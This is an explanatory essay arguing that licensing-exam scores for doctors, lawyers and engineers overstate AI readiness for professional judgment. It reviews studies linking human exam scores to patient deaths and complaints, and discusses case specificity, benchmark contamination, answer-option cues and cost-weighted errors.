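# Why exam-style scores overstate AI readiness for context-dependent professional judgment

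## What do professional exams test, and what do they leave out?

A professional licensing exam is a standardised test that people must pass before a government lets them practise an occupation in which mistakes can do serious harm. In the United States, the states license doctors, lawyers and engineers, and most states use exams written by national bodies. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now tested on the same exams or on questions based on them, and the best models score near the top. Many people read those results as a sign that AI is ready for professional work.

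An exam-style score is the share of self-contained questions with agreed answers that a candidate gets right. Deployment readiness is whether a system is good enough for a stated task, in a stated setting, with a stated degree of human supervision. A model might be ready to draft discharge letters that a doctor checks, but far from ready to discharge patients by itself. How useful an exam-style score is for judging readiness for either job depends on what the exams contain and what else the states require of the people who take them.

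### The exams

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) and the test developer NBME run jointly in three parts called Steps. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes Step 1 as a test of the basic sciences, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge as a test of what a doctor needs to provide care under supervision, and Step 3 as a test of what a doctor needs to practise unsupervised. Candidates answer about 1,000 multiple-choice questions across the three Steps. Step 1 gives only a pass or fail, while the later Steps also give a three-digit score (USMLE, 2024).

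Many of the questions are vignettes, short written cases that give the candidate the facts needed to answer. One might describe a 24-year-old woman with a fever, a stiff neck and a rash, give the results of her spinal tap, and offer a choice of treatments. Someone has already talked to her, examined her, ordered the right test and left out most of what didn't matter. At least two expert committees also review every USMLE question, and they revise or discard material that is out of date or conflicts with current practice. A question on which good doctors would disagree is unlikely to pass this review.

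On the last day of Step 3, candidates do have to find some of the facts themselves. The day includes 13 or 14 computer simulations, each lasting up to 10 or 20 minutes, in which they order tests and treatments for a patient whose condition changes as simulated time passes. A separate USMLE exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, went further by having candidates interview and examine actors playing patients, but USMLE no longer gives it.

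Most new lawyers take the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the work of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Forty-one jurisdictions had adopted it by July 2025, according to CLEAR's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), which a committee of state chief justices and court administrators produced. The UBE takes two days. NCBE's *Resources for Legal Educators* sets out the parts:

- The Multistate Bar Examination has 200 multiple-choice questions, 25 of them unscored trial questions, and supplies half the total score. Its purpose, in NCBE's words, is to see whether a candidate can use legal principles "to analyze given fact patterns", which are the lawyer's equivalent of vignettes.
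- The Multistate Essay Examination consists of six half-hour essays and supplies 30 per cent.
- The Multistate Performance Test consists of two 90-minute practical tasks and supplies the remaining 20 per cent.

Each state sets its own pass mark. Texas requires 270 points out of 400, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*.

The performance test is the part of the older bar exam closest to a lawyer's ordinary work. *The Multistate Performance Test (MPT)*, published in NCBE's magazine The Bar Examiner, lists separating relevant from irrelevant facts and spotting ethical dilemmas among the tasks, so the exam tests more than memory. But candidates work from a folder called the File, which the Panza Maurer Law Library's *Bar Exam Preparation Materials* describes as containing all the facts of the case. Candidates who read it closely enough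 will find the facts they need. A practising lawyer can't count on this, because a client may have left a crucial letter at home.

NCBE is replacing the exam with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed the first sitting, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The new exam covers investigation, client counselling and negotiation as well as research, writing and legal analysis. The bar exam results that made AI news in 2023 came from the older exam, which runs until February 2028.

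Engineers take two exams from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). The Fundamentals of Engineering exam (FE) comes around the end of a degree, and the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam (PE), which covers one discipline, comes later. NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2026) gives FE candidates 5 hours and 20 minutes for 110 questions. The civil engineering PE has 80 questions in eight hours, and six minutes per question leaves time for real calculation. Candidates have a searchable reference handbook on the screen, and civil engineers also have the relevant design standards, so recall matters less than knowing which rule applies and working it through correctly. Answers are marked right or wrong, with no partial credit and no deduction for wrong ones. The PE is hard even for its intended candidates. NCEES put the pass rate for first-time candidates in the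 first half of 2026 at between 60 and 71 per cent across the five civil specialisms.

### What else a licence requires

Passing these exams is not enough to become a doctor or an engineer. In medicine, FSMB's *About Physician Licensure* explains that every state board also requires a medical degree and at least one year of postgraduate training, and some require two or three. Boards also check applicants' health, work history, and malpractice and criminal records, and sometimes interview them. Postgraduate training, called residency, usually lasts three to seven years, and most boards issue residents a permit to practise only within the supervised programme. During residency, senior doctors learn whether a trainee picks up the phone at night, asks patients the right questions, and notices when a patient is getting worse.

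Engineers also need experience to be licensed. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state statutes, requires it alongside education, exams, good character and five references. In North Carolina, applicants need at least four years of engineering experience if they have an accredited engineering degree and eight if their degree is unaccredited, according to *Eligibility for FE and PE Exams* (2024) from ITRE, a transport research institute at the state university. *PE Certification*, a guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, adds that the experience must show growing responsibility and that a licensed engineer must vouch for it.

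The order of these steps can change without removing the need for experience. Since July 2025, Georgia has let candidates sit both engineering exams before they have the required experience, as the law firm LGWM Law describes in *Georgia Restructures Professional Engineer Licensure Path with Passage of Senate Bill 125*. Candidates who pass both exams early still need that experience to get the licence.

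Licensing in law depends far more on the exam, because in most states a graduate who passes the bar exam and a character review can take on clients with no period of supervised practice. Even so, NCBE calls its multiple-choice test "only one of a number of measures" that examiners may use to judge competence. CLEAR surveyed more than 4,000 judges and 4,400 lawyers and found wide agreement that new lawyers often lack practical skills. Bloomberg Law's *State High Courts Should Push for Bar ‘Innovation,’ Report Says* (2025) quotes the committee as writing that the bar exam "has not covered many practical realities of the profession". These are opinions about new lawyers, not measurements of their work, though judges see a good deal of that work.

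States that have added supervised practice to lawyer licensing have mostly offered it as an alternative to the bar exam. Oregon's scheme, described in ABA Journal's *As new licensure pathways crop up, how are they doing?*, requires 675 hours of paid work under a licensed lawyer. Candidates must lead at least two client interviews or counselling sessions and two negotiations, and submit at least eight pieces of written work. By October 2025, examiners had assessed 1,333 pieces and passed 1,080, about four in five. Utah requires 240 hours and a written performance exam. Arizona's version is open only to people who narrowly fail the bar exam, and leads to a licence after two years of supervised work. Nevada has moved closest to the medical model, with a new plan that requires every candidate to complete both tests and supervised practice.

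### What supervised practice is for

Much of what a supervisor watches for is context-dependent judgment, which means making good decisions when the right action depends on the facts of the particular case. It has three parts, which usually occur together: finding those facts, weighing them by what is at stake, and knowing when to hand the decision to someone else.

A 58-year-old man tells his doctor that he has had indigestion for a week. When she asks, he adds that it comes on when he climbs stairs and goes away when he rests. It could still be indigestion, but it could also be a failing blood supply to the heart. That is a must-not-miss condition, meaning a diagnosis that may be unlikely but is so dangerous that a doctor has to rule it out. She can't do that in her office, so she sends him to hospital that afternoon instead of home with antacids. An exam vignette would have included the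 detail about the stairs, so she would not have had to ask for it.

A tenant asks a lawyer to make her landlord repair the heating. The lawyer looks through her papers and finds a court summons that the tenant had mistaken for another angry letter. The landlord has begun an eviction case, and she has until tomorrow to respond. The heating can wait, because she could lose her home if she misses the deadline. A week later, the landlord offers to drop the case if she moves out within two months. The lawyer can explain what the offer would mean for her, but the tenant decides whether to accept it.

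A factory owner wants to know if his roof can carry new cooling units, and the drawings from 1968 suggest that it can. On site, the structural engineer finds that someone has since cut a notch in a main beam for a pipe. She refuses to approve the units based on the drawings, because strengthening a beam unnecessarily would waste some of the owner's money, but an overloaded beam could fall on the people underneath. She also notices cracks in a wall that may mean the ground is moving. Soil is not her field, so she calls in a geotechnical engineer before continuing.

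Written questions can test some of this. Medical vignettes often ask for the best next step, which requires candidates to consider the stakes, and "refer to a cardiologist" can be one of the options. But a doctor in practice has to think of the referral without seeing it on a short list. Exams like NCEES's also don't deduct points for wrong answers, so a candidate who has no idea should always guess, while an engineer at work who has no idea should stop and ask.

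### What a score is evidence of

Exam results became the public measure of AI ability in 2023. Early that year, researchers reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In March, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with a table of its results on exams written for people, including the bar exam. The practice caught on because these exams are widely known to be hard, a computer can mark most of the answers in seconds, and the pass mark lets readers compare a model with human candidates.

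Leading models now score above 90 per cent on medical exam questions. A test with scores this high approaches saturation, the point at which it can no longer be used to distinguish between leading models. A gap between 95 and 96 per cent may be due to a few ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. But saturation is a limit of the test, and it doesn't settle how useful a model that scores 95 per cent would be in a hospital.

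Testing specialists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability people claim it measures. An arithmetic test full of long, wordy problems has less construct validity than it seems to, because it partly measures reading. The USMLE appears to have strong construct validity as a test of medical knowledge and the ability to apply it to a described case, but much weaker validity as a test of the ability to look after patients. The exam's owners call the skills it assesses "the basis of safe and effective patient care", which doesn't imply that those skills are all that such care requires.

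Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters, such as patient deaths or client complaints. It links the exam to field performance, meaning the quality and results of work with actual patients, clients or projects. A test can have high predictive validity while measuring little of the job. A vocabulary quiz might identify promising law students because people who know many words tend to read a lot and argue well. Similarly, a medical exam could predict who will make a good doctor without testing most of what good doctors do, provided that people who score well also tend to be good at the rest.

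## How well do exam scores predict the work of human professionals?

Doctors who score higher on medical exams have patients who die slightly less often, according to studies of several large sets of hospital records. This is the best evidence that an exam can predict how well professionals do their jobs. There is less evidence about lawyers, and it is more disputed, while there is hardly any about engineers.

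### Doctors' scores and patients' deaths

Much of the research on medical exams compares them with other exams. In one anaesthesiology study listed in the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, trainees who scored one standard deviation higher on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge later scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on an exam during residency. (About two-thirds of scores usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) That is a strong link, but both scores may reflect the same skill at taking exams.

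*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined whether doctors' exam scores predict patient deaths. It covered doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad and taken Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam to work in the United States. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with about a 4 per cent lower risk of death for patients.

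Norcini and other colleagues later used scores from all three USMLE Steps and 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same records in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, so the two papers count as one finding. Their analysis covers 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease between 2017 and 2019. After they adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 per cent lower odds of death (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 11 per cent). About 27 in every 1,000 patients died, so the difference is one or two deaths per 1,000.

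This effect is small, but no test of doctors could have shown a very large one. Abulela and colleagues estimated that only about 5 per cent of the variation in the likelihood of death lay between doctors, against 12 per cent between hospitals. Most of the rest came from differences between patients, some of whom arrived much sicker than others. The research was not fully independent, because it came from within NBME, which co-owns the exam. The records also did not include staffing levels or doctors' years in practice, so part of the apparent benefit of a high score could come from the jobs that high scorers get.

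In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients, through 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They compared patients' outcomes with doctors' scores on the exam that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses to certify specialists after residency, accounting for each doctor's hospital and years of experience. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. They were also 9.3 per cent less likely to return to hospital within a week. By 30 days the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5 per cent,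 and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

High scorers also called in other specialists 2.4 per cent more often. This could reflect better judgment about when to ask for help, but the number of consultations doesn't show whether the patients needed them.

Gray and colleagues also tested supervisors' ratings of the same doctors. Ratings from the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes, which weakens the case that supervisors see what exams miss. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7 per cent higher death rate than patients of low-rated ones, a difference well within chance. The uncertainty range also includes a death rate about 5 per cent lower, so the ratings may have had some value that the study could not detect.

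Supervisors' ratings do predict some aspects of how doctors treat patients. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, followed 9,340 doctors and found that those with low ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to draw patient complaints in their first year after training. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports a similar link with patients' own descriptions of how their doctors behaved. Supervisors may know which trainees are rude to patients without being able to predict which will miss a diagnosis such as a blood clot.

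ABIM (2025) has since announced similar results for its test for practising doctors. Among more than 4,000 hospitalists, patients of the higher scorers were again less likely to die or be readmitted. But these patients were treated in the two years before the test, so the results link knowledge to care without showing that scores predict later outcomes.

### Which parts of an exam predict complaints

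Canada is a useful comparison because its doctors took both a written exam and a practical one. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took the practical exam between 1993 and 1996 and later worked in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 patient complaints against them, and 17 per cent had at least one upheld complaint.

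The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 decision-making problems. Each problem focused on the points in a case where a mistake could hurt the patient, and candidates could lose marks for harmful actions as well as omissions. In the practical exam, doctors watched and graded candidates on 20 cases, many with actors playing patients. For each part, the table shows the relative rate of upheld complaints for a doctor who scored two standard deviations lower. A figure of 1.51 means a 51 per cent higher rate, and 1.00 means no difference.

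| Part of the exam | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.29 (within chance) |
| Written: decision-making | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| Practical: communication | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Practical: taking histories and examining patients | 0.98 (within chance) | 1.00 (within chance) |
| Practical: problem-solving | 1.02 (within chance) | 1.01 (within chance) |

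The multiple-choice score had some predictive value, but the decision-making score had more, even though it took up only a quarter of the testing time. The last two rows are evidence against the idea that more realistic exams predict better. The history-taking score came from watching candidates question and examine an actor, which is about as realistic as an exam gets, yet it had no relationship with complaints. Random error can't explain the contrast, because the decision-making and history-taking scores were about equally reliable. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making problems worked because their writers had picked the steps where doctors tend to make damaging errors. A history-taking checklist gives credit for many questions that make no difference to the patient.

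Higher decision-making scores also stopped predicting fewer complaints above 600. Complaints became more common as scores fell from 600 to 450, on a scale with an average of 500, and showed no systematic change outside that range.

### Case specificity

Exams need so many questions partly because doctors are inconsistent from case to case. In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State and McMaster universities looked for a general skill of clinical problem-solving by watching experienced doctors and students work through cases with actors playing patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that nearly everyone thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes, then gathered information to test them. The experts differed in having better first ideas, and how good those ideas were depended on what the doctor knew about that kind of problem.

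The groups also found that success on one case poorly predicted success on another. The correlation between cases was typically 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Medical educators call this case specificity. For example, a doctor who recognises a rare heart condition may miss an ordinary thyroid problem. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that this happens even among cases from a single specialty. The commentary *Clinical Reasoning* describes little consistency even between patients with the same diagnosis.

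The word "case" in "case specificity" may be slightly misleading. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students, each with about 35 written cases. About 80 per cent of the measurement error came from uneven performance on different questions within a case, and relatively little came from differences between cases. A student might order the right scan and then choose the wrong drug for the same patient. The paper therefore recommends two or three questions per case, but a good answer to one question is still weak evidence about the next.

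A long exam gets round the problem by averaging. If the average correlation between cases is r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an exam with n cases, meaning the correlation to expect between a candidate's scores on two such exams:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.15, one case has a reliability of 0.15 and 20 cases together have a reliability of 0.78, close to the 0.77 that Tamblyn and colleagues reported for the whole 20-case practical exam. The exam's communication score came from just three or four cases and had a reliability of about 0.41, so the true link between communication and complaints is probably stronger than the one in the table.

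Case specificity therefore limits what a score based on hundreds of questions can be used for, without undermining the score itself. A high average means that a doctor will get more cases right over a year, but it gives much less assurance that the doctor will be right about any one patient.

### Lawyers and engineers

The most direct test of whether bar exam scores predict lawyers' work compared the first-attempt scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers in Nevada with ratings of their work. Supervisors, peers and judges rated 26 skills on a scale from 1 to 5. Lawyers with total exam scores one standard deviation higher were rated about 0.1 points higher by supervisors and 0.2 points higher by judges, but no higher by peers. Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, calls the relationship between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive".

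"Negligible" may be too harsh. Before any adjustments, the total score explained up to 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on who gave them. The upper figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would be respectable for a single test. Ratings also bunched between 3 and 5, which left little room for large differences. However, about half of the 84 lawyers who had initially failed the exam received average or better ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pass mark separates competent lawyers from incompetent ones.

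The study has weaknesses that could have biased its result in either direction. Only 37 per cent of the lawyers contacted took part, and they nominated their own raters. The study provides some of the least favourable evidence in law, and one of its researchers, the law school dean David Faigman, had long been a critic of the exam, according to his own school (UC Law SF, 2025). The evidence in medicine has a similar weakness, because some of the most favourable findings come from an owner of the exam.

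Although the Multistate Performance Test is realistic, it explained no more than 3 per cent of the variation in anyone's ratings in Nevada, while the multiple-choice questions explained up to 10 per cent. The test has only two tasks, so case specificity could be enough to account for this result if it applies to lawyers as it does to doctors.

Other researchers have used professional discipline as the outcome. Kinsler studied 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee and found that those who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Anderson and Muller concluded from their models that lowering California's pass mark would lead to noticeably more discipline. These findings support the exam, but discipline is a crude measure of competence. Only about one American lawyer in 400 was disciplined in 2019. Discipline falls mostly on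 lawyers in solo or small practices, and it is often for conduct that has little to do with legal knowledge, such as ignoring a client's calls.

*Building a Better Bar* asked what new lawyers need to be able to do. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, ran the project with Ohio State University's law school. They held 50 focus groups with junior lawyers and, according to IAALS's *Better Lawyer Licensing, Part 1*, with lawyers who had recently supervised one. From these they identified twelve "building blocks" of minimum competence. *Building a Better Bar* lists professional conduct and an understanding of legal processes among them. The project recommends closely supervised work for students and sparing use of multiple-choice questions, according to Law Week Colorado's *IAALS Report Reimagines a ‘Better Bar Exam’*. This is evidence about whether the exam measures the right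 abilities (its construct validity), but it doesn't show whether the scores predict good work.

No well-known study links engineers' scores on the FE or PE exams to later design errors, complaints or structural failures. Such a study would be difficult because several people usually work on a design and check one another's calculations, serious failures are rare, and a weak beam may hold for twenty years until an unusually heavy snowfall. The exams may well predict good work, but nobody can currently give a figure for how well.

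### Range restriction

All of these studies understate how well exams predict professional work, because they can only measure the work of people who were allowed to practise. The data leave out the candidates who never passed, so researchers can observe only a narrow band of scores. This weakens the correlation between scores and later work, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be across everyone. Let r be the correlation among the people observed, and let u be the full spread of scores divided by the observed spread, with both measured in standard deviations. The corrected correlation is:

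r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula assumes that each extra exam point improves a doctor's work by the same amount everywhere on the scale, and that luck and other influences add the same amount of scatter everywhere. If so, widening the range of scores increases the variation in doctors' work that comes from the exam score, but not the scatter. The correlation rises because the score accounts for a larger share of the total variation.

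If the correlation is 0.25 among licensed doctors and the scores of all candidates are twice as spread out, u is 2. The top of the fraction is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the bottom is the square root of 1 + 0.0625 × 3, or about 1.09. Dividing gives a corrected correlation of 0.46. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it explains, so the correction raises the share of differences in doctors' work explained by the exam from about 6 per cent to about 21 per cent.

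Abulela and colleagues say their result probably understates the true relationship, partly because of range restriction. If range restriction halved the spread of scores in their data too, one standard deviation among all candidates would equal two in the study, and the 6 per cent reduction in the odds of death would become about 12 per cent.

But the correction assumes that the trend continues among people nobody observed, and in Canada the link between decision-making scores and complaints flattened out at both ends. The value of u is also often a guess. This defence is weaker for Nevada's result than for most, because the researchers used first-attempt scores and so included some people who failed the first time. Range restriction is a good reason not to dismiss an exam for a low correlation, but it doesn't prove that the exam works.

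### What a good score tells an employer

If two newly trained doctors have otherwise identical records, a hospital should prefer one who scored in the top quarter on her certification exam to one who scored in the bottom quarter. The higher scorer's patients will probably do a little better on average, although her score is a poor guide to how kindly she will treat them.

The same evidence doesn't support hiring someone with a top score and no training. Every doctor in these studies had been through medical school and at least some postgraduate training. The researchers measured how much a higher score adds among people with that training, and their studies included no untrained high scorers.

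The inference also depends on how people learn medicine. Students learn much of it on the wards, so someone who knows a lot has usually also seen many patients and worked hard. Even so, knowledge is only loosely related to other skills. Among the Canadian doctors, multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.36 with problem-solving in the practical exam, 0.21 with taking histories and examining patients, and only 0.10 with communication.

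Finally, an exam can leave out abilities that nearly every candidate has. Licensing exams don't check whether a doctor remembers what a patient told her yesterday or would notice him turning grey while she reads his chart. Examiners can safely assume that anyone who has finished medical school has these abilities, but an AI model could earn the same score without them.

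## Why does the inference weaken when the candidate is an AI model?

The studies of doctors give reason to trust a high exam score from someone who has been through medical school. The same score from an AI model is weaker evidence, partly because of how models learn and partly because of how exams present cases and count mistakes. In *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, No More Marking, a company that runs assessments for schools, makes the general point that a score matters only for what people can infer from it.

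### Someone else has gathered the facts

A vignette gives candidates the facts that a doctor in practice has to find. Suppose that treating a patient well takes three steps: gathering the facts, interpreting them, and acting on the interpretation. The chance of getting all three right is:

P(success) = P(gather) × P(interpret, given the facts) × P(act well, given both)

Suppose a model gets the necessary facts from 70 per cent of patients, interprets them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and then acts well 80 per cent of the time. It would succeed with about 53 per cent of patients (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80). But it would score 95 per cent on an exam that supplies the facts and asks for a diagnosis, because the exam tests only interpretation.

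These numbers are invented, but the product can never be higher than the lowest of the three. A perfect exam score would raise this model's success rate only from 53 to 56 per cent. A rival that scored 90 per cent on the exam but got the facts from 85 per cent of patients would succeed 61 per cent of the time, so the model with the lower exam score would be the better choice.

The formula underestimates success in some ways. Many patients get better whatever the doctor does, and a doctor who notices an inconsistency in a patient's account can ask more questions. If the first model repaired half of its failures to get the facts, its 0.70 would become 0.85. The steps also overlap. Doctors use their first ideas about the diagnosis to decide what to ask, so the knowledge that an exam tests also helps them gather facts. On the other hand, 0.95 may be too high for the middle step, because patients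 mention many irrelevant details that exam questions mostly leave out.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study that tested AI models on separate stages of diagnosis. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues gave 21 models 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, though newer models have since overtaken both. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that they did consistently worse at earlier steps, such as listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

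Some of that difference could come from the marking, since a list offers more ways to be wrong than a single diagnosis. But the early steps matter, because a doctor who never thinks of a condition won't order the test for it. The study also still used written cases, so it did not test whether the models could get the facts out of a patient. Tests of whole consultations, such as KlinikeBench, are meant to test that.

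### Skills that come together in people

A hospital can assume that a doctor who knows the signs of meningitis has also dealt with patients who describe them badly. It can't assume this of a language model, which can learn the same signs from text alone.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of this argument in 2023, after OpenAI announced GPT-4's exam results. In their AI Snake Oil newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Professional exams emphasise subject knowledge because practical skills are much harder to test in a standard way. As a result, the exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at". They also argue that memorisation is a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular question has probably seen many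 similar ones, and can answer it with shallower reasoning than a person would need.

The point about memorisation is the most outdated, because models have become much better at problems unlike those in their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a model to struggle with a new court decision because it would have little to draw on, but a model that can look up and read the decision has more to draw on. Their point about what the exams emphasise doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and would apply equally to a model that reasoned perfectly about every bar exam question but never asked a client to bring in her letters.

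*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that several benchmarks are very easy for people and hard for models, which makes it difficult to place both on one scale of ability. This is some evidence that abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. The AIME, a school competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A student who can solve them can also be trusted to multiply larger numbers on paper. Language models have had trouble with larger numbers, so their AIME scores were a poor guide to how well they would do on the same problems with less convenient figures.

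Comparisons of models' scores provide some further evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between models' results on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test. But the analysis included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, and a correlation based on so few could easily be far from the true one.

### Contamination and training towards the test

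Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Examiners disqualify a person who saw the exam paper the night before, but often nobody outside the company that trained a model can check whether its training data included the questions.

The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September but none published after 12 September, and its training data ended that month. It could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title.

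OpenAI checked its exam questions for contamination. It took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searched the training data for exact matches. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method brittle because it would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed.

How much contamination raises a score depends on how much of the test leaked. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers a share p of the others correctly, then:

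score = c + (1 − c)p

A model that can answer 85 per cent of new questions and has memorised a fifth of the test will score 88 per cent, only three points too high. A model that can answer 60 per cent of new questions would have to memorise seven-eighths of the test to score 95 per cent. That could happen with a benchmark whose questions and answers are all online, but could hardly happen with a new exam. The bar exam given to GPT-4 appears to have been new, and Microsoft and OpenAI tested it on medical questions that were behind a paywall, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of its success on those two exams.

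Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that 49 did nothing about contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A language model did the first round of scoring, and three researchers corrected it. The benchmarks' creators could have used only material written after the models' training data ended, or added a unique string of text so that developers could find the file and exclude it from training. Scores on any of the 49 could therefore be inflated, though the finding doesn't show that they are.

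Another solution is to keep writing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that uses six leading models in a round robin and can generate a new set of questions whenever the old one may have leaked.

Even when every exam question is new, a developer can still train a model towards the test by using thousands of practice questions. Human candidates also prepare this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. If they are right, practice questions will raise a model's score more than they raise its usefulness.

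### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions also provide information through their answer options. Suppose a model can answer 80 per cent of questions without seeing the options, and can eliminate all but two options on the rest. By guessing between those two, it would score 90 per cent on average, 10 points more than it would without the options.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on seeing the expected answer. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

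All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 (81%) to 29 (43%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got 18 to 25 fewer answers right.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models partly match patterns instead of reasoning. They argue that if a model had worked out the diagnosis, removing it from the list should have made no difference. But the altered questions may also be harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a candidate has to reject every other option, while a normal question only requires finding the best one. Exam questions usually ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and someone used to them may settle for the closest option. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how many doctors would have made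 the same mistake.

Even so, rejecting every available answer is a useful skill in medicine. A patient may arrive with a letter listing three possible causes for her pain, all of them wrong.

A more serious objection is that the models are old. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and all six models are now far behind the best. The two whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since leading models now generally work this way, the same test would probably find smaller drops today. Still, wrong answers rose from 5 to 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 3 to 14 for o3-mini, which had the highest score on the original questions. With only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19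 percentage points.

This objection is hard to avoid because developers release models faster than journals publish papers. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a larger study in which software agents stress-test 16 models on MedQA and on open-ended health conversations. The newest of the 16 dates from June 2025.

Altered questions can also move a test further from real practice. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that the data in such tests don't always match the structure or completeness of routine clinical records, or fit the way clinicians work. For example, "none of the other answers" is not a diagnosis a clinician could give. Bedi and colleagues' results are good evidence that the answer options were helping the models of early 2025, but they don't show how often those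 models would have been wrong in a clinic.

### Equal marks for unequal mistakes

An exam that gives one mark per question treats a missed heart attack like a wrongly named rash. Suppose that two systems each assess 1,000 patients, of whom 10 are emergencies. System A is right about 960 patients and system B about 900, so A looks clearly better. But A misses 8 of the 10 emergencies, and B misses only 1. If a missed emergency costs 200 and any other error costs 1, the totals are as follows:

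| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments | 960 | 900 |
| Missed emergencies | 8 | 1 |
| Other errors | 32 | 99 |
| Total cost | 8 × 200 + 32 = 1,632 | 1 × 200 + 99 = 299 |

System A has the higher score but does more than five times as much harm as System B. B's advantage doesn't depend on the exact figure of 200. The two systems do equal harm when a missed emergency is about 9.6 times as harmful as another error, and B does less harm at any higher ratio.

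Someone still has to decide what the ratio should be. Many of B's other errors might be false alarms, and sending 99 healthy people to an emergency department would delay care for those who need it. An already overcrowded hospital might reasonably give false alarms more weight. A percentage score removes the decision by fixing the ratio at 1, which hardly any doctor would choose.

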